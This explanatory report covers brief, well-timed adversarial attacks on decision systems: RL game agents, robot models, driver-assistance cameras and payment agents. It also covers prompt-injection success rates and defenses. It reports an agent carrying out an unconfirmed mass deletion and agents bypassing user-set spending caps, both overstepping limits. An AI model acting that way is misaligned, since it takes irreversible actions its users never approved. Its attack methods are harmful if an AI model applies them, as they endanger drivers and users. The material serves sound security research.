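# Brief, well-timed attacks on AI decision systems

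## What makes a moment decisive

An automated decision system repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Such systems play video games, steer cars, trade securities and pay invoices. A time-localized attack misleads one of them only during a short, chosen period, while a persistent attack keeps up its deception or its access over most of the system's operation. Brief attacks matter because a system that decides correctly almost all of the time can still fail if its one wrong decision settles the outcome.

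### Agents and their steps

Researchers call a system that observes and acts in this way an agent. One cycle of observing and acting is a step, and a whole run of steps is an episode. In a video game, a step may last a fraction of a second. An agent built on a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) takes larger steps. In each one, it calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result, and picks the next call. In the tests built for such agents in *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an episode averages about 16 steps.

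Some of these steps matter far more than others, partly because of deadlines. In the game Pong, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, because the player has time to bring the paddle back. The same move loses the point when the ball is close. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce its measure of how much a decision matters.

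Irreversible actions have a similar effect, even without a time limit. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits the corrections still open to the agent, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it. Agents do not reliably slow down at such points. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents know when not to act, Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation, deleting an archive folder it had just created.

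An early step can also matter more than a late one because its output feeds into the steps that follow. If an agent adopts an unverified assumption at step two, it builds the later steps on that assumption. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same process in planning, where small disturbances at each stage of reasoning can add up to a large change in behavior. The decisive step may therefore come well before the visible damage.

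### Consequence and the critical window

The consequence of a step is how much the outcome suffers if the decision at that step is wrong. To define it exactly, let *s* be the situation at step *t*, *a* the action the agent would normally take, and *a′* the action the attacker induces. Let *Q* be the expected value of the rest of the episode, given an action now and normal behavior from then on. Then

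*C*(*t*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a′*).

*C* is measured in the task's own units, such as points, dollars, or meters from the curb. It is calculated as if the agent behaves normally after the attack, so it accounts for any recovery the agent would make unaided. This is why *C* is close to zero when the Pong ball is far away.

Grushin and colleagues define a closely related measure, true criticality, as the expected drop in reward when random actions replace the agent's own for *n* steps in a row. They estimate it by saving a simulation at step *t*, running it forward normally, then running it forward many times with random actions and averaging the difference. These repeated simulations are usually too slow for live use, so they calibrate quicker signals, such as how strongly the agent prefers its best action over its worst, against the simulated values.

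Random mistakes are a poor model of an attacker, who may be able to choose the most harmful action. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, of which nine are harmless and one loses 100 points. A random choice loses 10 points on average, but an attacker who can choose the action makes the agent lose all 100. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road, where almost any error seems harmless until the driver turns the wheel sharply and hits a wall. The same second of driving may therefore be safe against one attacker and critical against another, depending on which wrong actions each can cause.

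A critical window is a period when *C*(*t*) exceeds a stated threshold. An episode may contain several such windows or none. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) also uses a threshold, but measures importance by how widely the expected results of the available actions differ. Setting the threshold requires judging how much loss is tolerable, and a window has no definite length until the threshold is set.

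Some evidence suggests that only a few steps matter. Grushin and colleagues use their criticality measure to derive a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take while the loss stays, with high confidence, within a set tolerance. For one agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47 percent of its losses fell within the 5 percent of moments with the smallest margins. The result covers only one agent and one game, but it gives an idea of how much an attacker or a supervisor might gain by choosing when to act.

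### How easily the agent errs

Susceptibility is how easily an attacker can make the system decide wrongly at a given moment. It depends on the method of deception, and two methods recur in the research.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that changes the model's output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the typical case as an image that people still recognize correctly but the model puts in a class of the attacker's choosing. Any wrong label counts as a success against an image classifier, but *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attack on an agent should be measured by how much it reduces the agent's reward.

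Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in what a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because an agent receives its instructions and the emails, files or web pages it handles in one combined input, with no firm boundary between them. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a public competition in which participants made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful injection against each of 13 leading models.

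Studies of such attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack changes the decision or outcome as the study defines it. This rate depends a good deal on the number of tries. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, five injected tasks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 25 tries at each task, the average rose to 80 percent. It would have been close to 100 percent if every task had a 57 percent chance on each independent try, so some tasks must have almost never worked. Newer models do much better. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports a rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. For a time-localized attack, the relevant rate depends on how often the window opens. An attacker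 gets one try at a one-time decision but many at a job the agent repeats every morning.

An attack's success rate does not measure how much harm a success would do. CAISI's five tasks included both sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. An agent can also be easiest to fool at one point in an episode and do the most harm if fooled at another. Mou and colleagues held the style of injection fixed, varied when the agent first encountered it, and found that early injections succeeded more often, but an irreversible action may well come late. The attacker then has to choose between these two points, unless a deception begun early can last until the later one.

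Multiplying the probability of an error by its consequence gives an expected loss. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a scheme for deciding which of an agent's actions to check, compares a database search and a transfer that each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The search is easy to repeat, but the transfer is irreversible, so its expected loss is higher. In a simulation, checking the actions most likely to be wrong left 14.75 percent of episodes with a seriously harmful action. Checking those with the highest expected loss left 5.82 percent for the same amount of computing, though it sent nearly twice as many actions to a human for approval. The simulation used assumed values for how well each type of check works, so the result ranks the two rules but does not predict real losses. It also concerns ordinary errors, which affect high-consequence actions only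 by chance, whereas an attacker can target those actions.

### Three durations

Whether a brief attack succeeds depends on how long the critical window lasts, how long the deception lasts, and how long the defender takes to respond. The attack budget, which is the maximum number of steps or amount of time in which the attacker may interfere, limits how long the deception can last.

The time to hazard runs from the start of the attack to the first dangerous or irreversible state. The response time is how long a defender needs to notice the attack and complete a correction. Starting the correction is not enough, because a driver who reaches the brake half a second before a collision will still crash. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) sets out this timeline for cars, using 2.5 seconds as the average time a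 driver takes just to begin a correction.

An attack succeeds when the deception covers enough of the critical window to change the decision and the time to hazard is shorter than the response time, both measured from the start of the attack. How much of the window it must cover depends on the system. A single false reading can redirect a payment, but a car has mass, so an attack must last long enough to change its motion. In one set of simulations, Zhou and colleagues tested acceleration attacks lasting between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. No attack outside the critical window led to a hazard, and attacks inside it had to last at least 1.5 seconds to cause one.

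The deception may also end long before the harm occurs. Removing the false input at that point does not help, because the wrong action is already under way and must itself be corrected.

### A payments agent

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices in ten-minute episodes of 200 steps, each lasting three seconds. At step 139 it reads a supplier's account number and fills in a payment order for $50,000. At step 140 it sends the money, and nobody can reverse the payment. The attacker can falsify what the agent sees at step 139, but not at any other step.

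An error at most other steps costs a few dollars of repeated work. An error at step 139 costs $50,000, because an agent that behaves normally afterwards sends the order as written. With a threshold of $1,000, the critical window consists of steps 139 and 140. Deceiving the agent at one of these steps, 0.5 percent of the episode, is enough to cause the loss. The attack needs only a false fact in the right place, not an injected instruction. Even if the agent accepts the false number only once in fifty tries, the expected loss is $1,000 per try.

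The same false information would have no effect at step 20, as long as the agent reads the number again at step 139. Even at step 139, it would have almost no effect if the agent routinely compared the finished order with a trusted record before sending it, unless the order changed between the comparison and the sending (a check-to-use race).

If the bank can recall a transfer for one hour, the agent is no harder to fool, but the transfer becomes irreversible about an hour after the false reading instead of three seconds after it. If an alert reaches a clerk within 15 minutes and the recall takes five more, the clerk can reverse the transfer in time.

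| Arrangement | Time to hazard | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, prompt alert | 3 seconds | 20 minutes | Money lost |
| One-hour recall, prompt alert | About 1 hour | 20 minutes | Money recovered |
| One-hour recall, one check a day | About 1 hour | Up to a day | Money lost, unless the check falls early enough within the hour |

The right to recall a payment reduces the consequence only if the clerk catches false payments in time. Suppose the clerk catches nine in ten within the hour, at a cost of $40 for each recall. The consequence at step 139 is then 0.1 × $50,000 + 0.9 × $40, or $5,036, which is about a tenth of what it was but still above the $1,000 threshold. To bring it below the threshold, the clerk would have to catch more than 98 percent. *POLAR* (2026), a method for grading an agent's tool calls by whether later calls can undo them, similarly gives credit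 for a time-limited undo only if the limit still holds in the state the agent has reached.

Some AI agents have access to money, and their limits do not always hold. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed policies their users had set and lifted spending caps.

### Neighboring kinds of attack

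Persistent deception gives the defender more chances to detect it than a time-localized attack does. A sensor may read wrongly all day, or an intruder may have access for months, and security teams track the days from first access to discovery as dwell time. How long a deception lasts is separate from how long ago the attacker prepared it. Chu sorts attacks on agents by the gap between planting and harm: none, within one session, across sessions, or unrelated to sessions. A false document can sit in a folder for weeks and still be a brief attack, because it deceives the agent only in the minute when the agent reads it.

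The time-localized attacks considered here differ from backdoors, which can also look brief. To plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a certain pattern in the input later sets off the wrong behavior. The trigger can be a date, in which case the model behaves well until that day. The misbehavior may last only a moment, but the fault has been in the model since training, and Chu notes that standard safety training does not remove such triggers. Time-localized attacks target an unaltered system through its observations or the commands it sends out.

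An attacker using a timing side channel measures how long a computation takes and infers something secret from it, such as part of an encryption key. NIST's classification separates attacks that make a system perform wrongly from attacks that extract information. Timing side channels extract information and leave the system's decisions correct, so they have little in common with the attacks in this report.

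## Game-playing and robot-control agents attacked at a few chosen steps

Much of the research on time-localized attacks concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, such as a video game score. The agent's policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action, and its return is the total reward over an episode. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, so a small perturbation of the input can change the action.

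### When to attack

The first attacks on these agents perturbed every observation in the episode. Lin and colleagues pointed out that this makes the attacker easier to detect and is often unnecessary, since many games give rewards at only a few steps. They treated the choice of when to attack as an optimization problem.

Let an episode have *L* steps, and let *s*(*t*) be what the agent would normally observe at step *t*. The attacker chooses a perturbation *δ*(*t*) and a switch *b*(*t*), which is 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 if not. The agent then receives *s*(*t*) + *b*(*t*)*δ*(*t*). The attacker tries to make the expected return as small as possible while keeping to the attack budget Γ:

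*b*(1) + *b*(2) + … + *b*(*L*) ≤ Γ, with Γ much smaller than *L*.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real game. There are 2 to the power *L* ways to choose the steps, which for only 100 steps is more than 10³⁰. The attacker also cannot judge the steps separately, because each wrong action changes everything the agent observes afterwards. Lin and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. If π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy assigns to action *a* in situation *s*, their preference function is

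*c*(*s*) = max π(*s*, *a*) − min π(*s*, *a*),

the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions. The attacker perturbs a step when *c* reaches a threshold β, and looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take the action it had ranked last. The idea is that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly when any action will do and concentrates it when one action is necessary.

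The paper's example is Pong. At step 84 the ball is near the paddle, and the agent has to move up to meet it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.95, "stay" 0.04 and "down" 0.01, so *c* is 0.94. At step 25 the ball is far away, and the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so *c* is 0.03. With any threshold between these two values of *c*, the attacker perturbs step 84 but not step 25, and the agent moves down and misses the ball.

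Grushin and colleagues check quick signals like the preference function *c* against simulated losses. This function measures how strongly the agent favors an action, which can differ from the consequence *C* of getting that action wrong.

Lin and colleagues tested the method in five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command) on agents trained with two algorithms. On average, attacking 25 percent of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. This was good evidence that steps differ in importance, but a quarter of an episode is long for an attack meant to be brief. The threshold β also puts no firm limit on the number of attacks, so an attacker who sets it too low may use up the budget before the best moment arrives.

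A second method in the same work steers the agent toward a state the attacker has chosen. The attacker trains a model to predict future video frames, searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the target state, and perturbs each observation so that the agent takes the next action in the sequence. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70 percent of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The method needs a perturbation at every step, but it introduced the idea of choosing an attack by predicting its outcome.

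### Looking several steps ahead

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used prediction to pick the moment as well. Their critical point attack relies on a prediction model, a neural network that takes the current state and an action and outputs the next state. By feeding each output back in, the attacker can simulate several steps. At each step *t*, the attacker does the following:

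1. Simulate *M* steps in which the agent behaves normally, and note the final state *s*(*t* + *M*).
2. Simulate the same *M* steps for every possible sequence of *N* wrong actions, with the agent behaving normally once the wrong actions end, and note each final state *s′*(*t* + *M*).
3. Compare the results using the Danger Awareness Metric, DAM = |*T*(*s′*(*t* + *M*)) − *T*(*s*(*t* + *M*))|.
4. Attack if the DAM of some sequence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise wait one step and repeat.

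*T* is a measure of danger that the attacker has to define for each task. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, it is the distance between the car and the center of the road. Since the agent acts normally after the *N* wrong actions, the metric leaves out damage the agent would quickly repair, much as *C* does. Sun and colleagues also tried using the predicted reward instead of *T*, but those predictions became inaccurate further into the future.

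In one TORCS run, no steering error at step 36 would have put the car in much danger within three steps, so the attacker waited. At step 64, one particular error would have done so by step 67, so the attacker perturbed only the observation at step 64. One wrong steering command was enough to make the car crash or lose control. When checked in the simulator, the method's predictions of critical moments were 81.5 percent accurate. In Pong and Breakout, two Atari games in which the player uses a paddle to keep a ball from getting past, the attack needed two steps.

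In the second method, the attacker replaces the hand-written measure of danger with another agent, the antagonist, which learns over many practice episodes when to attack. Its reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, the antagonist outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a wrong action for the victim. If the number is above 0.5 and some of the budget is left, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes that action.

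Sun and colleagues tested the antagonist on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents balance a pole or make simple jointed figures run and hop. It needed to attack for one step in Hopper, two in InvertedPendulum, three in Walker2d and five in HalfCheetah. A step in these tasks lasts about 4 milliseconds, so even the longest attack took about 20 milliseconds, too little time for a human supervisor to respond.

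They also reran the preference threshold on the same games, which gives a direct comparison:

| Task | Preference threshold of Lin and colleagues | Critical point attack | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Breakout | 5 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| TORCS | About 80 steps | 1 step | Not reported |

The table is a better guide to the improvement than the contrast between "25 percent of steps" and "two steps". Lin and colleagues measured the loss of reward over a whole episode, in which the agent can miss many balls, whereas the two-step figure is the number of attacked steps needed to make the paddle miss once. Looking ahead cut the number of attacked steps by a factor of two or three in Pong and Breakout, and by far more in TORCS, where one crash ruins the rest of the run.

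In TORCS, the one-step preference threshold tended to select moments when the car was on a straight, because the agent earns more reward there and strongly prefers one action. But a steering mistake on a straight is easy to correct. The critical point attack simulates the next few steps to find moments when the agent cannot recover, and it concentrated on the steps near a corner, where the car was unstable.

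### Deciding before the best moment arrives

An attacker who can predict three steps ahead still has to decide whether to attack now or save the budget for a better opportunity later in the episode. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues studied this choice in *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021). In their setting, inputs arrive one at a time and the attacker may alter at most *k* of them. The attacker cannot go back to an input that has passed.

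They treat this as a version of the *k*-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the best *k*. If the employer is hiring only one person, the standard rule is to reject roughly the first 37 percent of candidates, then accept the first one who is better than all of those. With a long list of candidates, this rule finds the best one about 37 percent of the time.

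The researchers' algorithm for larger budgets, Virtual+, is similar. The attacker first watches for a while without attacking, keeping a list of the *k* most valuable moments so far, then strikes whenever a new moment would make the list, until the budget runs out. The researchers proved that for budgets below five, no other rule with a single waiting period has a better guarantee of coming close to the choice of an attacker with full foresight.

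Suppose an episode has ten steps, the attacker can afford two attacks, and the waiting period lasts four steps. The loss that an attack would cause at each step is:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 3 | 12 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 20 | 2 |

After step 4, the list holds 18 and 12. The attacker skips step 5, which is worth too little, and attacks at step 6 because its 15 points beat the 12. The list becomes 18 and 15. The attacker skips steps 7 and 8, which also fall short, and uses the second attack at step 9 for 20 points. The total is 35 points. An attacker who knew the whole table in advance would have scored 38, and one who attacked the first two steps would have scored 15.

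The rule can also fail completely. If the values at steps 2 and 9 trade places, the list holds 20 and 18 after the waiting period. No later value beats 18, so the attacker never strikes. When the order is random, the two best moments both fall within the first four of ten steps about 13 percent of the time.

The theory applies only loosely to agents. Mladenovic and colleagues ran their experiments on image classifiers, where altering one image has no effect on the next, whereas a successful attack in a game changes the rest of the episode. Decisive moments in a game also do not come in random order. In Pong, for example, they recur as the ball returns to the paddle. An attacker who has watched earlier episodes may therefore need no waiting period, while one who faces an unfamiliar system may miss a decisive moment that comes early and only once.

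### Agents that carry a memory forward

The Atari agents in these experiments base each action on the last few frames. Many newer control agents also use a world model, a learned model of how their surroundings change. Dreamer, a well-known family of such agents, learns a policy partly from imagined sequences of future states. It compresses each camera image into an internal state and combines it with the state from the previous step, so a false image can affect later decisions even after the image has gone.

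In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four Dreamer-style agents on 20 simulated tasks. Half were robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or closing a window, and half control tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking. They used five kinds of attack, each aimed at a different part of the agent. An attack that lowers the agent's estimate of how well things are going did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Attacks that directly push the agent toward different actions did the most damage in only 12, so testing only the agent's immediate choice of action could miss some of the worst failures.

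They studied timing on four of the control tasks. The table gives results for two of the agents, averaged over the five kinds of attack. Each figure is the agent's average score across a range of perturbation sizes, as a fraction of the maximum possible score. For comparison, the two agents scored 0.91 and 0.87 with random noise on every frame.

| Frames attacked | Share of frames | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
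|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Three of these schedules perturb the same number of frames, but attacks in the first half of the episode did the most harm. ARB4WM attributes this to memory, because early errors enter the agent's internal state and influence decisions after the attack has stopped. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation may account for part of the difference. An agent that falls over early can lose reward for the rest of the episode, while one that falls over late has already collected half of it. Separating the two effects would require restoring the agent's internal state when the attack ends while leaving the physical situation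 unchanged.

The sparse attacks in ARB4WM had little effect: with three clean frames between perturbed ones, both agents scored about as well as they did under random noise, apparently because the clean frames corrected their internal state. Lin and colleagues also attacked about a quarter of the steps, but did as much damage as attacking every step. The agents, tasks and perturbations differed, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much good timing matters. But ARB4WM's sparse attacks followed a fixed schedule regardless of what was happening in the task, so an agent that does well against them could still fail if an attacker chose the same number of frames carefully.

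### Robots that follow written instructions

Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two recent attacks on these models use opposite approaches to timing, though neither is brief.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can observe only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. The attacker uses those frames to design a patterned patch, which then stays in the robot's view for the rest of the run. The patch sits where the model's attention is strongest and draws that attention away from the objects named in the instruction. It also pushes the arm toward sharp changes of direction.

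In simulation, patches designed from 10 frames made robots running OpenVLA, an openly available model, fail in 33 to 83 percent of episodes, depending on the type of task. With 40 frames, the range was 72 to 90 percent. In the longest tasks, which can last 520 steps, patches designed from the first 10 frames caused a failure rate of 71 percent. So the attacker does not need to know how the run will unfold, but the patch still deceives the model for most of the run.

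Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed a textured ball, 3 centimeters in radius, to place in a robot's workspace. While optimizing the texture, they weighted later errors in the arm's path more heavily, reasoning that a run begins with rough positioning and ends with precise movements. In simulation, the ball lowered the average success rate of two models by 31 to 40 percentage points. On a real two-armed robot, one model's success rate over five tasks fell from 43 to 18 percent and the other's from 60 to 28 percent.

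These results do not establish that the late steps are the most vulnerable. The ball was present throughout, and the researchers never compared weighting the late steps more heavily with weighting all steps evenly. Removing the whole path-error term reduced the drop in one model's success rate from 32 to 23 points, but that shows only that the term helps the attack. Another test suggests that exposure time matters. A larger ball did less damage, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to slip out of the camera's view as the arm moved.

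Neither study tried a pattern that appears only while the gripper closes. The evidence that attacking a few well-chosen steps can defeat a control agent still comes from simulated games, cars and simple jointed figures.

### How much the attacker has to know

The attackers in the timing experiments have extensive access to the agent. To use the preference threshold, an attacker must read the action probabilities from the agent's network, compute a perturbation from the network's internal workings, and alter the image before the agent receives it. Researchers call this white-box access. The critical point attack also needs a prediction model, which Sun and colleagues trained on data from the agent's training. For the Atari games, that model used the contents of the console's memory instead of the picture on the screen. The antagonist needs no prediction model, but it must train against the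 victim for millions of frames.

In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the preference threshold depends on access to the agent. They reran it with an attacker who had full access to the agent, and with one who could use the game but not the agent and so had to develop the attack on substitute agents. The table gives the range of average scores over four target agents.

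| Game | No attack | Timed attack with access | Timed attack without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 356 to 427 | 44 to 58 | 68 to 70 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 to 3,864 | 1,098 to 1,240 | 2,745 to 2,856 |
| Pong | 19.8 to 21.0 | −17.9 to −10.8 | 18.1 to 20.0 |

Without access, the attack remained strong in Breakout, lost most of its effect in Chopper Command, and had almost no effect in Pong. Perturbing every frame without access also failed in Pong, so the problem was probably the perturbations and not their timing. An attacker may be able to use a substitute to learn when a game's critical moments occur, but still be unable to make the real agent err then.

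He and colleagues also propose a stronger attack, which did succeed in Pong without access, lowering scores to between −19.0 and −16.1. It trains a network on 40,000 recorded episodes of earlier attacks, so that each new perturbation builds on the previous ones and favors those that did the most harm. The word "temporal" in its name refers to this connection. This persistent attack perturbs every step, so its success does not show that a brief one would work under the same conditions.

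Simulation also helps the attacker because the simulated world pauses while the attacker computes. In simulated hopping and walking tasks, He and colleagues needed 14 to 16 milliseconds to compute a perturbation for the timed attack. A robot that acts every 4 milliseconds, as the simulated MuJoCo agents do, would move past the chosen step before the perturbation was ready. Their own attack takes 2 to 3 milliseconds once trained. An attacker could also prepare perturbations in advance, but would have to predict what the agent will observe.

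White-box simulation therefore overstates what an outsider could do today, by an amount that varies widely between tasks. White-box access is not always essential, however. In one of the tasks in ARB4WM, perturbations developed on one agent transferred well to others, and Yang and colleagues designed their ball using only the models' outputs, which took about a week of computing on one high-end processor. But both of those attacks were persistent. White-box access helps developers testing their own agents, because they can find the weakest moments sooner and get a cautious estimate of the risk.

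### What a defender can do within a few steps

When an attack lasts only one or two steps, the defender has little to detect. In Pong, one detector that He and colleagues tested flagged 69 percent of the frames that the timed attack had perturbed. If its errors are independent, an attack on ten frames would go unnoticed less than once in 100,000 attempts, but an attack on a single frame would go unnoticed 31 percent of the time. The detector also has to flag the attack in time to change the agent's action.

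*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes a defense that can respond within the same step as the attack. A second network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and the agent's recent actions. The policy processes both the predicted frame and the real one. If the two lead to very different action probabilities, the defense treats the real frame as an attack and lets the agent act on the prediction. In five Atari games, the defense detected attacks better than the alternatives tested, and the agents earned more reward under attack.

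This approach works better against a brief attack than a persistent one, because the frames before a brief attack are genuine and the prediction starts from good information. The prediction is poor when important things happen at random, which also limited the steering attack of Lin and colleagues. A new enemy on the screen, for example, can look like an attack. If the defender loosens the threshold to avoid these false alarms, a patient attacker can wait for an unpredictable moment to strike.

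Other defenses make the agent harder to fool. In adversarial training, developers expose the agent to perturbed observations so that it learns to act correctly on them. He and colleagues found that the timed attack then had little effect in Pong, lowering the trained agents' scores by less than three points. Their own attack still reduced the same agents' scores to between −12.1 and −8.0, so resistance to one known attack is weak evidence that an agent will resist another.

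The same caution applies to filtering the input. ARB4WM found that compressing or smoothing the images restored some of the lost performance, but much of that benefit disappeared when the attacker took the filter into account. Smoothing also hurt performance in the pole-balancing task, where the agent depends on fine details such as the exact angle of a thin pole.

A defender can also limit the harm a wrong action does instead of trying to prevent the action. In the TORCS attack, a single false observation could turn the wheel to any angle. If a separate controller limited how far the steering could change in one step, the attacker would probably need to deceive the agent for several steps in a row, which would give a detector more frames to examine and the agent more chances to recover. Slowing down before corners would have a similar effect. Both measures have drawbacks. The steering limit,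 for example, would also make the car slower to swerve around a real obstacle.

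## Driver-assistance systems misled for seconds or less

A driver-assistance system warns the driver, brakes or steers while a human remains responsible for the car. An attacker can often reach its camera just by displaying a picture beside the road. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) studied "split-second phantoms", pictures that appear for a fraction of a second. They tested two commercial products: Tesla's Model X, whose Autopilot software controls the car, and the Mobileye 630, which only alerts the driver.

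### A stop sign in an advertisement

In the best-known test, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) put a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign inserted for half a second. They report in *Demo* that Autopilot detected the sign and stopped the car in the road.

To find out how long a sign has to be visible, researchers projected stop signs onto a screen two meters in front of a Tesla at 24 frames per second, for between one frame and one second. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The Mobileye needed only about 125 milliseconds. Ben Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED article, and Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* both give that figure for the Mobileye,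 though some accounts give it for the Tesla. An earlier test, *MobilBye* (2019), fooled the Mobileye 630 PRO with a 100-millisecond projection but failed with anything shorter, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

Designers make these systems wait briefly before reacting so that dirt on the lens does not set off the brakes. They keep the wait short because a car going 60 kilometers per hour travels about two meters in 125 milliseconds and almost seven meters in 400.

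The brief image fools an object detector because the detector matches shapes, edges and colors. Its training pictures contain real signs and pedestrians but no projections labeled as fake, so it never learns to tell them apart. According to *bAdvertisement* (2022), the Mobileye 630 PRO does not even use an object's color or surroundings.

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but its software acted on the camera's readings when they conflicted with the other sensors'. Ben Nassi told WIRED that Tesla had taken a "better safe than sorry" approach, and that a car that ignored everything its other sensors missed would probably have some accidents. Radar and ultrasonic sensors could expose a pedestrian projected onto bare road, because nothing solid is there. They would help less with the billboard, because a screen, like a stop sign, is a flat, solid object.

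Charlie Miller, a security engineer at the self-driving company Cruise, objected that the attack would fail against most fully autonomous cars because they carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and is unaffected by what a billboard shows. The objection is fair for pictures, but lidar can be fooled in other ways. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), a tilted mirror produced false laser returns that the detection software labeled as a car. Autoware, an openly available self-driving system, stopped in every simulated attack episode and in none of the control episodes. The paper's proposed defense removed more than 98 percent of the false returns, and the software formed no track from the rest.

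Nassi and colleagues designed their own countermeasure, GhostBusters, for cars that rely on a camera. It checks each detected sign with four small neural networks:

- The context network looks at the surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures that a real sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves.
- The light network looks for unusual brightness.
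- The depth network uses the motion between video frames to judge whether the scene has depth.

Another network combines the results. In tests, GhostBusters detected 99.4 percent of phantoms without rejecting any real signs, compared with 97.6 percent for a single network. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign.

These tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The 5,108 test images came from the same night-time recordings as the training images, and the phantoms in them were projections, not signs on a bright screen. Even if all the test images had shown real signs and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be one in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 50 signs a day would ignore a real one about once a month.

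### How memory prolongs a brief error

A detector may miss a car in one video frame and find it in the next. Driving software therefore keeps an estimate of each object's position and velocity, called a track, and updates it with every frame. Jia, Lu and colleagues describe typical settings for a camera running at 30 frames per second in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019). With these settings, the software opens a track after detecting an object in six frames and deletes the track after 60 frames without a match.

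These settings defeat an attacker who simply hides an object from the detector, because the track survives for two seconds. Even if the attack worked on 98 percent of frames, it would succeed 60 times in a row only about 30 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues found a quicker way, which they call tracker hijacking:

1. A patterned patch on a car makes the detector lose the car's true outline and report one slightly to the side.
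2. The false outline is close enough to the expected position that the software assigns it to the car's existing track. The track acquires a false sideways velocity.
3. The attack ends and the detector finds the real car again, but the track has moved too far away to match it.
4. The old track continues for up to 60 frames as a car that does not exist. The real car has no track until the software has detected it six more times.

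On 20 video clips of real driving, the attack needed two or three frames on average to succeed. With three frames, nearly every attempt succeeded, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25 percent of the time.

A false car cutting across the lane for two seconds could cause an emergency stop, but a real car that disappears for a fifth of a second matters only if it is already very close, since a car at 60 miles per hour covers about five meters in that time. The experiment used recorded clips, so it shows what the tracking software would report but not how a car would have responded.

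Some production cars keep a traffic sign in memory for longer, from the moment they detect it until they pass its location. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from leading US brands and found that this kind of memory is common. An attacker therefore has to fool the camera only once to make a false sign appear, but has to fool it every time it could detect the sign to hide a real one.

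If the camera has *n* independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works on each with probability *p*, then

probability of making a sign appear = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

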